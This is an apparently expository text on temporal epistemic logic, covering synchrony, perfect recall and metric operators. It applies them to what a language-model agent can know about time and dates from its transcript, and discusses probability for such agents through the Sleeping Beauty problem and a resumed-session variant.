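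The trick of putting a blank state in front of every run no longer works, because a formula can now refer to that state. Past operators also let a formula describe the whole system. If the initial state is unique, P(Z *false* ∧ L◇φ) is true exactly when φ is true at some point of some run. P and Z *false* pick out tick 0, where the agent considers the start of every run possible, and ◇ then reaches any point of those runs.

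### The parity example

Synchrony has a larger effect. Halpern and colleagues note that, for every number m, the formula "it is tick m" ⇒ K("it is tick m") is valid in synchronous systems once the language has a "yesterday" operator. One might hope that adding all these formulas as axioms would be enough. But a proof is finite and uses them only up to some largest tick. An agent that reads its clock correctly up to that tick and afterwards cannot tell one tick from another satisfies every formula used in the proof. So these axioms cannot prove any law that such an agent breaks, and some laws of synchrony are of this kind. French and colleagues give an example:

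L(x ∧ H(x ⇔ Z¬x)) ⇒ K(H(y ⇔ Z¬y) ⇒ y)

H(x ⇔ Z¬x) means that, at every tick so far, x has been true exactly when "weak yesterday not x" was true. At tick 0, Z¬x is automatically true, so x is true. Because x was true at tick 0, Z¬x is false at tick 1, and so is x. At tick 2, x is true again, and so on. If x has followed this pattern and is true now, the present tick must be even.

The left side of the formula requires only that the agent cannot rule out a point where this holds. On the actual run, x may have behaved quite differently. But in a synchronous system, every point the agent cannot rule out has the same tick as the actual point. If one of them has an even tick, they all do, so the agent knows that the tick is even.

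The right side follows because the tick is even at every point the agent cannot rule out. If y has followed the alternating pattern at such a point, y is true at even ticks, so it is true there. The agent therefore knows that if y has followed the pattern, y is true now. It need not know whether y has followed the pattern, and only the time connects x with y in the formula.

The formula fails for the agent waiting for its tests, whose state is the same at ticks 1 and 2 on most runs. Let x and y both stand for "the tick is even". In the waiting state, the agent cannot rule out tick 2, so the left side is true. It also cannot rule out tick 1, where y has followed the pattern and is false, so the right side is false.

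### A finite automaton as a clock

French and colleagues capture synchrony with two rules. The first is SYNC:

From α ⇒ β, infer α ⇒ Kβ, provided that α and β have no letters in common.

The rule needs the proviso because otherwise p ⇒ p would yield p ⇒ Kp, and agents would know every truth. The proviso ensures that α can guarantee β only through a condition that does not depend on what the letters stand for, and the only such conditions the language can express are about the tick. An agent that always knows the tick can therefore work out β whenever α is true.

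To see why the rule is sound, suppose that α is true at tick j of one run, and that the agent cannot rule out a point on another run where β is false. By synchrony, that point is also at tick j. We can build a new system whose runs are pairs of old runs, taking the values of the letters in α from the first run of each pair and those in β from the second. This causes no conflict because the formulas share no letters. Each local state in the new system is a pair of old local states, so the new system is also synchronous. At tick j of one of its runs, α is true and β is false, so α ⇒ β is not a law.

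The parity formula now has a short proof. Let α be x ∧ H(x ⇔ Z¬x) and let β be H(y ⇔ Z¬y) ⇒ y. The law α ⇒ β is purely about time, so SYNC gives α ⇒ Kβ. If the agent considers α possible, it then considers Kβ possible. By K5, if it did not know β, it would know that it did not, and so could not consider Kβ possible. The agent therefore knows β.

The second rule, AUT, introduces a clock into a proof when the letters already there do not carry enough information about the time. The clock is a finite automaton without input. It has finitely many states, a fixed starting state, and a rule that determines each next state from the present one. A *characteristic formula* describes how it runs. For a clock that shows only whether the tick is even, the formula is

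P(Z *false* ∧ x ∧ □((x ⇒ ○¬x) ∧ (¬x ⇒ ○x)))

AUT then allows us to infer β from χ ⇒ β, provided that χ is a characteristic formula and shares no letters with β. We can add such a clock to any system without changing anything else, by choosing new letters for its display. So a statement that follows from the presence of the clock, but does not mention it, must also be true without the clock.

Because the automaton has finitely many states, it must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. It shows the exact time before some tick k, and after that only the remainder when the time is divided by some number n. For example, with seven states numbered 0 to 6, where 6 leads back to 3, the display runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 3 and so on. A display of 2 can only mean tick 2, but a display of 4 could mean tick 4, 8, 12 or any later multiple of four. The parity clock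 is the case where k is 0 and n is 2.

These limited clocks are enough, even though a synchronous agent always knows the exact tick, because each proof concerns a single finite formula. In their completeness proof, French and colleagues sort formulas by how deeply the knowledge operators are nested and build an automaton for each level. Each automaton's state at a tick is the set of all descriptions, built from the formula's parts, that could be true at that tick. The other runs an agent considers possible must be at the same tick, so this set determines which descriptions are available for them.

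The complete system for synchrony has no axiom or rule that contains both a knowledge operator and a temporal one. SYNC has only knowledge operators, and AUT has only temporal ones. They interact because a law about time can be the premise of SYNC. French and colleagues still find the system complicated and think a simpler one would be interesting.

### Perfect recall in one line

Perfect recall becomes easier to axiomatize. In place of KT3, with its two nested "untils", French and colleagues cite van der Meyden for a past-time axiom, which Halpern and colleagues give as:

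(Kφ S Kψ) ⇒ K(Kφ S Kψ)

If an agent has perfect recall, the following axiom is valid: if the agent has known φ ever since some time when it knew ψ, it knows that this is so. This is because what the agent knows at any point depends only on its local state there, and every run it cannot rule out has taken it through the same local states in the same order. Those runs may differ in how long each state lasted, but the meaning of "since" does not depend on the number of ticks, so the axiom holds with or without a clock. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding it to the usual axioms for knowledge and the past gives a complete system for perfect recall.

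If φ is trivially true, the axiom reduces to PKψ ⇒ KPKψ, meaning that an agent that once knew ψ knows that it once knew ψ. For example, an agent that saw a file disappear after its own delete command will always know that it once knew the file was gone, even if someone later restores it.

For an agent without a clock, "yesterday" is less useful than "since", because the agent may be unable to tell whether a tick has passed. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* therefore defines an operator for the moment just after a program thread's own latest step, however many steps other threads have taken since. If the thread knew φ at that moment, and no step by another thread can make φ false, then φ is still true. Similarly, an agent whose last command showed that a server was running can conclude that it still is, but only if nothing else could have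 stopped it in the meantime. The proof system for this logic is sound but not intended to be complete.

French and colleagues axiomatized synchrony and a unique initial state separately. They left to future work the combinations of these properties with each other and with perfect recall and no learning. The four properties give sixteen combinations, and no published work appears to settle all of them. Synchrony with perfect recall would suit an agent whose context records every event with its time. Some laws for this pair are easy to find, such as YKφ ⇒ KYφ, which is KT2 stated from one tick later, but it is hard to prove that a list of laws is complete.

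There are partial results for this pair. *An Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Perfect Recall and Past* gives axioms for a richer language that also covers what groups of agents can bring about, and proves them complete for part of that language. *Non-axiomatizability for Linear Temporal Logic of Knowledge with Concrete Observability* shows that satisfiability under perfect recall is undecidable, with or without synchrony, when a "concrete" semantics replaces abstract local states, and concludes that this version has no axiomatization. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies how to check a given system. For what it calls positive specifications, the computation needed grows only polynomially with the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

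### Time without ticks

Time in the outside world does not come in ticks. If it is dense, there is another instant between any two, so the operators "next" and "yesterday" don't make sense. "Until" and "since" still make sense because they require only that instants be ordered.

Mikulás, Reynolds and French (2009), in *Axiomatizations for temporal epistemic logic with perfect recall over linear time*, study agents with perfect recall when time is an arbitrary linear order, the integers, the rational numbers or the real numbers. They propose axioms for all four cases and show that the axioms are complete for arbitrary orders and for the rationals. They also show that no finite list of axioms is enough when time is an arbitrary linear order that is common knowledge among the agents.

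The reals are harder to axiomatize than the rationals, partly because they have no gaps. If a light starts on and switches only once, real-valued time has either a last instant when it is on or a first instant when it is off. Rational time may have neither, because the switch can fall at the square root of two. Axioms for the reals have to exclude such cases. Goldblatt (2023) recalls in *Strong completeness of a first-order temporal logic for real time* that finitely many axioms do this when the logic has no knowledge operators.

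### Measured durations

None of these languages can directly express "the tests started exactly 90 seconds ago" in wall-clock time. Ninety Ys in a row express this if a tick is a second, but if a tick is a turn of the conversation, they mean ninety turns ago. Moving to real-valued time does not help, because formulas built from "until" and "since" depend only on the order of events. If the time line is stretched so that 90 seconds become an hour, the order stays the same and every such formula keeps its truth value.

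*Metric temporal logic* adds the missing measurements by attaching an interval to each operator. P₌₉₀b means that the tests started exactly 90 seconds ago, and P with the interval from 60 to 120 means that they started between one and two minutes ago. *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic* (Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2012) proves that if the intervals may have fractional endpoints, this logic can express everything that first-order logic can about order and fixed rational distances on the real line. The logic needs fractions to express, for example, that an event will happen twice within the next second, which requires dividing the second into halves.

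Over the real numbers, however, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula with exact distances is satisfiable. The problem remains decidable if one adds only "within one time unit from now" to the ordinary operators.

With whole ticks, measurement mainly makes formulas shorter. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* counts distances in steps and writes them in binary, so a distance of 90 takes seven digits instead of ninety operators. One of its uses is to state how quickly an agent must discover a fault f:

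□(f ⇒ ◇[0, D] K P f)

Whenever a fault occurs, the agent must know within D steps that one has occurred. Suppose a background job can fail silently, and an error message always follows, but with no upper limit on the delay. The agent will eventually know of every failure, but it won't meet this requirement for any D.

*Runtime Verification* shows that, with real-valued timestamps, a monitor needs only a single timer to check whether the latest event of some kind falls within a given interval. It resets the timer whenever such an event occurs. Checking a system against such formulas is decidable if they do not mention knowledge, but soon becomes undecidable if they do. The notes assume that the observer sees the exact time of every event, so it never confuses two histories with different timestamps. The agent with the tests does not see these times, so P₌₉₀b can be true without the agent knowing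 it.

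## What can be known under each combination of assumptions

A metric formula can express that a job started exactly five minutes ago. Whether the agent knows this depends on its local state. A small system is enough to show what synchrony and perfect recall each contribute to that knowledge.

### A job from tick 3 to tick 8

Each tick is one minute. In every run, the agent is idle at tick 0 and starts either the full or the quick test suite at some later tick. The message "finished" arrives at some tick after that, and the run ends. There is a run for every combination of suite, tick when the suite starts and tick when the message arrives, and runs may begin on any date. In the actual run, the agent starts the full suite at tick 3 and receives "finished" at tick 8.

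A designer could build the agent's local state in at least four ways:

| Contents of the local state | State at tick 8 | Possible starts | Possible durations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| latest message | "finished" | tick 1 or later | 1 minute or more |
| latest message, clock | "finished"; clock at 8 | ticks 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 minutes |
| all messages | "started full suite", "finished" | tick 1 or later | 1 minute or more |
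| all messages with their times, clock | "started full suite" at 3, "finished" at 8; clock at 8 | tick 3 | 5 minutes |

An agent that keeps only the latest message has neither synchrony nor perfect recall. "Finished" can arrive at many different ticks and after either suite, so the agent's state determines neither the time nor its earlier states. Adding a clock makes the system synchronous, but the agent still forgets which suite it ran. Keeping all the messages without a clock gives the agent perfect recall but not synchrony, and the design with a clock and all the messages has both properties.

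A fifth design keeps all the messages without their times and adds a clock that shows the current tick. This agent is synchronous but does not have perfect recall, because its earlier states included clock readings that it no longer has. Without the clock, it would have perfect recall. For example, if the agent started the full suite at tick 3, its state at tick 4 contained "started full suite", whereas if it started the suite at tick 6, its state at tick 4 contained no message. Its state at tick 8 can be the same in both runs. A harness would produce this agent by displaying the time in a single line that it overwrites before each call to the model. Putting a time on each message as it arrives avoids the problem.

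### The eight combinations

In the next table, S stands for synchrony, P for perfect recall and U for a unique initial state. "Yes" means the agent knows the answer at every point of every system with the listed properties, and "no" means it does not know the answer at some point of some such system.

| Question | none | U | S | S, U | P | P, U | S, P | S, P, U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
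| What is the current tick? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| How many ticks ago did I take this action? | no | no | no | no | no | no | if recorded | if recorded |
| In what order did I go through my past states? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Did I take this action? | no | no | no | no | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded |
| What is the calendar date? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
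| Which run is this? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

An action is *recorded* if, whenever the agent takes it, the agent's next state shows that it has just done so. With perfect recall, the agent can also know that it has never taken a recorded action, because taking it would have left such a state in its sequence.

The four designs account for every "no". All of them start in the same local state on every run, so a unique initial state does not turn any "no" into a "yes". Even the agent with all the times has no information about the date. Two runs may differ only in the date, so the agent cannot tell which run it is on.

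A "no" means that the assumptions don't guarantee the knowledge, though the agent may still have it. For example, the agent with only the latest message has neither synchrony nor perfect recall, but it would know how long a job took if that message read "finished in 5 minutes". A timer that starts with the job would also show the duration, without showing the start or end time.

### Now minus then

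Elapsed time is m − k, where m is the current tick and k is the tick at which the agent's state first showed the action. In the example, m is 8 and k is 3.

With synchrony alone, the agent knows m, because every point it cannot rule out is at tick 8. It does not know the starting tick, which can differ between these points. With perfect recall alone, the agent knows the order of its states, because that order is the same at every point it cannot rule out. It therefore knows that it started the full suite after being idle and before the result came. The sequence does not include how long each state lasted, so the agent knows neither m nor k.

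If the system has both synchrony and perfect recall, and the agent cannot distinguish (r′, m′) from (r, m), then m′ = m by synchrony. As in the proof of KT2, the local-state sequences at the two points are the same and have one entry for each tick, so the agent was in the same state at each tick up to m on both runs. If its state first recorded the action at tick k on one run, it did so at tick k on the other. The agent therefore knows m and k, and so the elapsed time m − k. It also knows the time between any two recorded events in its past.

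Halpern and colleagues mention an older, weaker definition of synchrony, under which an agent's state must never recur on the same run but may occur at different ticks on different runs. An agent can meet this definition without a clock that shows the right time. Suppose the agent's state is just the reading of a clock that someone set arbitrarily before the run began. The reading never recurs on a run, but 14:08 might be tick 3 on one run and tick 8 on another, so only the weaker definition holds.

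If the agent also has perfect recall, the two definitions are equivalent. Its present state then determines its sequence, which has one entry per tick, so the length of the sequence gives the tick. If the clock runs at the right speed, an agent that remembers it showing 14:00 at the start and now sees 14:08 knows that eight minutes have passed, even if the correct time is 09:31.

### Step clock and wall clock

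The same argument applies to a language-model agent's transcript, as long as the harness only appends to it. If every step adds some text, the same transcript never occurs twice in a run. If markers also show where each step ended, the transcript contains all its earlier versions, so the agent has perfect recall. The system is therefore synchronous when a tick is a step, and the agent can work out the tick by counting the turns in its transcript. Counting tokens also works, but the agent then has to know where the first prompt ended.

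If a tick is a second instead, the same agent still has perfect recall but loses synchrony, because its transcript doesn't change between steps, which may be two seconds or a weekend apart. The agent belongs in the "S, P" column when ticks are steps and in the "P" column when ticks are seconds.

Even a transcript with a time on every message is not strictly synchronous to the second, because it does not change while the agent waits. But the model computes nothing during the wait, so knowing the time matters only when the harness calls it. If each call brings a message with the current time, the agent knows the time at every call, apart from the seconds it then spends generating its reply.

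A longer tick can also restore synchrony. An agent whose every prompt contains the current date is synchronous if a tick is a day, although it cannot tell morning from evening. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1998) discusses modelling time more coarsely as one of two solutions to a different problem. Agents need common knowledge to coordinate, but they can never strictly attain it because their timing is imprecise. In both cases, the model can no longer describe differences smaller than a tick.

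### Bounds in place of a clock

An agent with perfect recall and no clock can always work out a minimum for the elapsed time. Each change of state takes at least one tick, so if its state has changed forty times since it started a job, at least forty ticks have passed.

For a maximum, it needs more. Fagin and colleagues study systems in which nothing limits how slowly agents work or how long messages take. If such a system contains a run r, it also contains a run r₁ at half speed:

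r₁(2m) = r₁(2m + 1) = r(m)

The system also contains runs with silent intervals of any length between events. The agents go through the same states in the same order in all these runs, so no agent can put an upper limit on how much time has passed.

A limit on how long results can take rules out the slowest of these runs. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* treats such limits, for example a rule that all messages arrive within five rounds, as part of the environment's protocol, the rules by which everything outside the agents behaves. Suppose that in the small system every result arrives within five ticks of the start. The agent that keeps all its messages but has no clock now knows that its job took between one and five minutes. The agent with a clock and only the latest message knows at tick 8 that the job started between tick 3 and tick 7. Both agents can now rule out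 longer durations, but neither can determine the exact one.

Bounds can also convert a count of steps into seconds. Suppose an agent's transcript shows that it has taken 40 steps since it started a job, and that every step takes between 2 and 9 seconds, including any pause before the next one. If the steps took d₁, d₂, …, d₄₀ seconds, then

40 × 2 ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₄₀ ≤ 40 × 9

so between 80 and 360 seconds have passed. If any combination of step lengths is possible, this is all the agent knows about the duration. It knows that more than a minute has passed and that ten minutes have not, but it cannot tell whether five minutes have.

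Whether that is good enough depends on the decision the agent has to make. If the job has a time limit of 300 seconds, the agent knows through step 33 that the limit has not passed, because 33 steps take at most 297 seconds. From step 150 on, it knows that the limit has passed, because 150 steps take at least 300 seconds. From step 34 to step 149, it does not know whether the limit has passed.

The range widens by seven seconds with every step, but a clock reading narrows it again. If the agent learns at step 30 that exactly 100 seconds have passed, the total at step 40 is between 120 and 190 seconds, because the ten steps in between take 20 to 90 seconds.

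The bounds have to cover every kind of gap. If one of the 40 steps was a wait for the user, and users may stay away as long as they like, the elapsed time has no upper limit. The agent then knows only that at least 78 seconds have passed, from the other 39 steps, plus any minimum for the wait. To have an upper limit, the agent also needs to know how many steps there were. If its limited context shows only the last 25 steps, it knows that at least 50 seconds have passed but has no upper limit, because it does not know how many steps came before.

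The same calculation works in reverse. If an agent has lost its transcript but has two clock readings 360 seconds apart, it knows it took between 40 and 180 steps in that time, provided it was working throughout.

As with the time limit on background commands, the agent knows all this in the sense of K even if the model was never given the bounds.

### The date at the start

Suppose two instances of an agent start with the same first prompt, one on a Monday and the other on a Thursday. Their local states are identical, so neither knows what day it is.

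*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) associates each state e of the environment with the set L(e) of local states in which the agent might start. In general, if e is the date on which the run begins, the agent is sure to know this date at tick 0 if and only if L(e) and L(e′) share no state for any two different dates e and e′. If all instances start with the same prompt, L(e) is the same for every date, so the condition fails whenever more than one date is possible. If the harness writes the date into the prompt, the sets do not overlap and the condition holds.

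They also define a special case in which the environment *uniquely determines* the agent's initial state, meaning that L(e) never has more than one member. A fixed prompt meets this condition, because every date leads to the same initial state. To know the date, the agent must be able to infer it from its state, which this condition does not guarantee.

When an agent has a unique initial state, meaning that every run begins in the same local state, it knows which state it began in. But at the start it cannot know anything that varies between runs, such as the date. Including the date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the beginning of the context, helps because it makes the initial states differ.

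Whether an agent knows the date at the start depends on the definition of a unique initial state. French and colleagues fix only the agents' local states, so a system can include runs that begin on different dates, in which case the agent does not know the starting date. Halpern and colleagues fix the whole global state, so every run must begin on the same date if the environment's state includes the date. The agent then knows the starting date even if nobody has told it, and if the system is also synchronous and a tick is a minute, it always knows the current date. It has this knowledge only because the stronger definition excludes every run in which the agent would have the same information but be wrong about the date.

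Halpern and colleagues assign truth values to points, not to global states. A propositional letter that stands for "it is Monday" can therefore be true at the start of one run and false at the start of another, even if the two global states are identical. This cannot happen in the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, where the letter's truth depends only on the global state. For the stronger definition to determine the date, an analyst has to either adopt the textbook's convention or include the date in the environment's state and interpret the letter accordingly.

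Knowing the date at the start of a session is also different from knowing it later. Fagin and colleagues call a statement *stable* if it remains true once it is true. By KT1, an agent with perfect recall never loses its knowledge of a stable statement. "This session began on 5 March" is stable, but "today is 5 March" stops being true at midnight. If a system prompt reads "Today's date is 5 March" and the user returns to the session two days later, the agent can still infer from the prompt when the session began, but not the current date.

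To work out the present date, the agent has to add the elapsed wall-clock time to the starting date and time, and it may know the elapsed time only within bounds. If the prompt gives the starting time as 14:00 on 5 March, and the agent has since taken 40 steps of 2 to 9 seconds each, it knows that it is still 5 March. If the session instead began at 23:57, the present time is between 23:58:20 and 00:03, and the agent cannot tell whether it is 5 or 6 March.

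### Remembering states and remembering actions

The "if recorded" entries would be unnecessary under game theorists' definition of perfect recall. Game theorists represent a decision problem as a tree and group the points where a player must choose into *information sets*. A player knows which information set it is in, but not which point within the set it is at. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's *experience* at a point as the sequence of information sets it has faced and actions it has taken on the way there. The player has perfect recall if its experience is the same at every point within each information set.

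In one of their examples, a player chooses between two actions at an information set d₁ and then reaches d₂, where it no longer knows which action it chose. The two possible experiences differ in the first action, so the player has imperfect recall under the game-theoretic definition. If we translate the problem into a system and use the information sets as local states, the sequence is d₁, d₂ on both branches, so the player has perfect recall under the systems definition. Both definitions describe the player correctly, because it remembers every state it was in but no state contained its choice. The agent that keeps all its messages would be in this position if its first message read "started" without naming the suite.

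*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) defines *A-loss recall* as the case in which a player forgets only its own actions, meaning that any two histories it confuses first diverge at one of those actions. If they first diverge at something the player observed, the paper calls this *signal loss*. An agent that runs commands has A-loss recall if it forgets only which commands it ran, and signal loss if it forgets what a command printed.

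An agent that remembers its past states can sometimes work out its past actions from them. In Halpern's account, a protocol is a function from an agent's local states to its actions, or to probability distributions over actions. If the protocol is deterministic and the same on all runs, each past state determines what the agent did in it. This fails if the agent chooses at random. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same context can lead to different commands. Such an agent needs the command in its transcript to know which one it issued.

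An agent can also infer facts about its past from the plan it is following. Halpern discusses an example from Piccione and Rubinstein in which chance puts a player at one of two points, x₁ or x₂. The player knows at first which point it is at, but if it continues, it reaches an information set where it has forgotten. The best plan it can make in advance is to stop at x₁, but to continue from x₂ and then choose R. Once at x₁, however, it would do better to switch to a plan to continue and then choose L. If it switches, and remembers at the next choice which plan it is following, it can infer that it came from x₁ even though it has no record of having been there.

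Halpern concludes that drawing an information set around two points does not settle what the player knows, because the drawing does not show whether the player's state includes its current plan. An analyst who models the local state has to decide whether it includes the plan. Halpern made the argument at greater length in 1997, in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*. The same question arises for software agents, because an agent that has lost the output of a test but still has the to-do item "fix the failing login test" can infer part of what the output showed.

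The two definitions also treat repetition differently. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. They call this *absentmindedness*, which means that a single path passes through the same information set twice. If d is that information set, the driver's experience is d at the first exit and d, *continue*, d at the second. Because these experiences differ within one information set, the driver has imperfect recall. The local-state sequence omits consecutive repetitions, so it is d at both exits. By that definition the driver has perfect recall and lacks only synchrony.

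Whether the driver has perfect recall also depends on the model. If it includes the stretch of road between the exits as a separate state, the driver leaves d and returns to it, and perfect recall fails under both definitions. Halpern makes the same point about a similar puzzle in which a person sleeps between two awakenings. The person has perfect recall if the model omits the sleep, but not if it includes the sleep as a state.

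A player with perfect recall in the game theorists' sense always knows how many moves it has made, because its experience gets longer with every move. This gives it a step clock for its own moves, but it may still not know how many moves the others have made. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) therefore separately assumes that games are *timeable*, which intuitively means that all players know how many actions have occurred in the game whenever they play. This rules out absentmindedness but allows a player to forget what the actions were. Timeability is close to synchrony without perfect recall, with a clock that ticks once for each action by any player.

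An agent that hands a task to a helper can have perfect recall in a game that is not timeable. After making ten moves, the agent knows how many it has made and what they were, but if the helper may take any number of moves before answering, the agent does not know the total number of moves in the game so far.

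## Probability for an agent that cannot tell the time

An agent that does not know how much time has passed may still have to act. For example, the agent whose steps each last between 2 and 9 seconds does not know after 40 steps whether its 300-second limit has passed. If the step lengths are independent and uniformly distributed over that range, the total has a mean of 220 seconds and a standard deviation of about 13, so the job is almost certainly still within its limit. The operator K does not distinguish a remote possibility from a likely one, so an agent also needs probabilities for many decisions.

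### From runs to points

An analyst can often say how likely each run is, for instance from how often users come back late. The agent, however, needs probabilities for the points it might be at. In a synchronous system, these are easy to calculate from the probabilities of the runs. All the points the agent cannot rule out are at the same tick, so each run contains at most one of them. Each of these points gets the probability of its run, divided by their total so that the results add up to one. If three runs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and the agent's state rules out the first run, the remaining points in the other two get 1/2 each.

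Without synchrony, a run can pass through the same local state many times. The agent that waited 300 minutes for its user was in the same waiting state at 300 points in the run. The probability of that run does not determine how likely each of those points is, or whether a run with 300 such points should count for more than a run with five.

Philosophers discuss the same problem in other terms. David Lewis argued in 1979 that people assign probabilities to *centred worlds*, each consisting of a possible world, a time and an individual. Centred worlds can represent *self-locating facts*, such as what time it is now, which someone might not know even after learning the whole history of the world. Halpern compares a run to an ordinary possible world and a point to a centred world, except that a point has no designated individual.

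### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle about such facts is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga took up in 2000 from Piccione and Rubinstein's work on imperfect recall. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What probability should she then assign to heads?

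One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of awakenings follow heads.

Halpern models the problem with two runs. Beauty is in state b before the experiment, w when awake during it and a afterwards:

heads: b, w, a

tails: b, w, w, a

When Beauty is in w, she cannot rule out three points, one on the heads run and two on the tails run. Halpern considers two general rules for assigning probabilities in such cases. Let I be the set of points the agent cannot rule out, Pr(r) the probability of run r, and N(r) the number of points of I on r.

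The *Halpern–Tuttle rule*, which Halpern and Mark Tuttle published in 1993, keeps the relative probabilities of the runs:

P(r) = Pr(r) / Σ Pr(r′)

P(r) is the agent's probability that it is on run r, and the sum covers all runs r′ that pass through I. The rule does not divide P(r) among the points on r, though one can also assume that those points are equally likely.

The *Elga rule*, Halpern's generalization of Elga's answer, gives every point in I the probability of its run and then normalizes:

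P(r, m) = Pr(r) / Σ N(r′) Pr(r′)

Adding up the probabilities of the points on a run gives P(r) = N(r) Pr(r) / Σ N(r′) Pr(r′), so a run gets more weight if it contains more of the points. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the Elga rule gives it 1/3.

The rules agree exactly when N(r) is the same for every run through I with non-zero probability. In a synchronous system N(r) is always 1, so they always agree. In other systems they can give very different answers. In a variant by Halpern, the coin lands heads with probability 0.99, but tails leads to 9,900 awakenings. Under the Elga rule, Beauty is 99 percent sure of tails when she wakes.

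### A session that the harness resumes

Software can easily end up in Beauty's situation. Suppose a harness saves a session and later resumes it either once or three times, with equal probability. It restores the same saved context each time, and that context contains no date or count, so the agent has no record of earlier resumptions.

| Statement | Halpern–Tuttle rule | Elga rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
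| The harness resumes this session only once. | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The harness resumes it three times. | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| This is the first resumption. | 2/3, if points on a run are equally likely | 1/2 |

The Elga rule gives "only once" a probability of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3) = 1/4. Among 1,000 such sessions, about 500 have one resumption and 500 have three. The sessions with one resumption are half of all sessions but account for only 500 of the 2,000 resumptions, or a quarter. The two rules therefore describe different frequencies, and "half the time" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it refers to sessions or resumptions.

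### The missing clock and the missing memory

Halpern argues that Beauty's difficulty comes from asynchrony, meaning that she does not know the time, rather than from the drug. In the two-run model she has perfect recall, since her local-state sequence is b, w at every awakening. The model also fits a story without a drug, in which Beauty stays awake but does not notice time passing, and the experiment lasts either one round or two. She forgets nothing in that story but faces the same question about the coin.

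However, as Halpern acknowledges, she has perfect recall only if the model leaves out her sleep. With a sleeping state s, her sequence is b, s, w on Monday and b, s, w, s, w on Tuesday. Including sleep seems more faithful to the original story, in which she forgets Monday's awakening. If she remembered it, she would recognize Tuesday, and the puzzle would disappear.

Halpern's claim still holds for the disagreement between the rules. They can differ only if some run contains several points that the agent cannot rule out, and this never happens in a synchronous system, even if the agent forgets other things. If Beauty has a calendar beside her bed, the drug no longer matters, because both rules give heads 1/2 on Monday, and on Tuesday she knows the coin landed tails. In the original story, forgetting causes the problem by removing her only way of telling the day. An agent that never had a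 way to tell the day would have the same problem even with a perfect memory.

### Bets per resumption and per run

A standard way to find out someone's probabilities is to ask which bets they would accept. Suppose the agent earns $1 at each resumption for correctly saying whether the session has one resumption or three. Always answering "one" earns it $0.50 on average, and always answering "three" earns it $1.50. It should therefore bet as if three resumptions were three times as likely as one, which matches the Elga rule. If it can earn the dollar only once per run, both answers are worth $0.50, which matches the Halpern–Tuttle rule. The same is true if someone offers it a single bet at only one of its resumptions, provided the offer reveals nothing.

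Halpern notes that Beauty could assign heads probability 1/2 and still bet on tails if the bet pays out at every awakening. The agent's state is the same at every resumption, so in effect it chooses one policy for all of them, and the probabilities of the runs are the only probabilities needed to find the best policy. The designer also needs to know how often a mistake does harm. A wrong guess that leads the agent to email the user does harm at every resumption, but if the agent overwrites the same draft each time, only the last version matters.

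For the same reason, arguments from *Dutch books* are inconclusive. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against the answer 1/2, and it also works for the resumed session. Beforehand, the agent pays $2 for a ticket worth $4 if there are three resumptions. At each resumption, it pays $1 for a ticket worth $2 if there is only one. If there is one resumption, the agent loses $2 on the first bet and gains $1 on the second. If there are three, it gains $2 on the first bet and loses $1 at each resumption, so it loses $1 overall in both cases.

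Halpern constructed a mirror-image Dutch book against 1/3. In the session case, the agent first pays $2 for a ticket worth $4 if there is one resumption. Once resumed, it pays $3 for a ticket worth $4 if there are three, and this bet counts only once however often the agent accepts it. The agent again loses $1 whatever happens. Each book relies on a rule for settling bets that suits the opposite answer.

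### Waking up as evidence

Elga himself argues for 1/3 without relying on bets. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because she wakes on Monday either way. Elga infers that "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" are equally likely even before she learns the day. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and heads has probability 1/3.

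Halpern agrees with Elga that Beauty should give heads probability 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. But he denies that, before she learns this, her probability of heads conditional on its being Monday must also be 1/2. He adds runs in which the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. Once they have told her, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives heads 1/2. If they rarely tell her and have not done so, the rule gives heads about 1/2. If Monday and Tuesday are also equally likely given tails, it gives heads 2/3 conditional on its being Monday. Halpern takes this to refute Elga's argument for 1/3, but not the answer 1/3 itself.

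Lewis, who defended 1/2, thought Beauty should raise her probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. This is hard to accept. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, recounts an argument by Draper and Pust that a Beauty who does this would take one bet on Sunday and another on Monday that together guarantee a loss, even though she knows the day both times.

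Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, traces the whole dispute to a choice of prior probabilities. Milano's model has four states, one for each combination of coin and day, including "heads and Tuesday", when Beauty is asleep. Let α be the prior probability that it is Monday given heads. Beauty then learns that she is awake, which rules out "heads and Tuesday", and Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | awake) = α / (1 + α)

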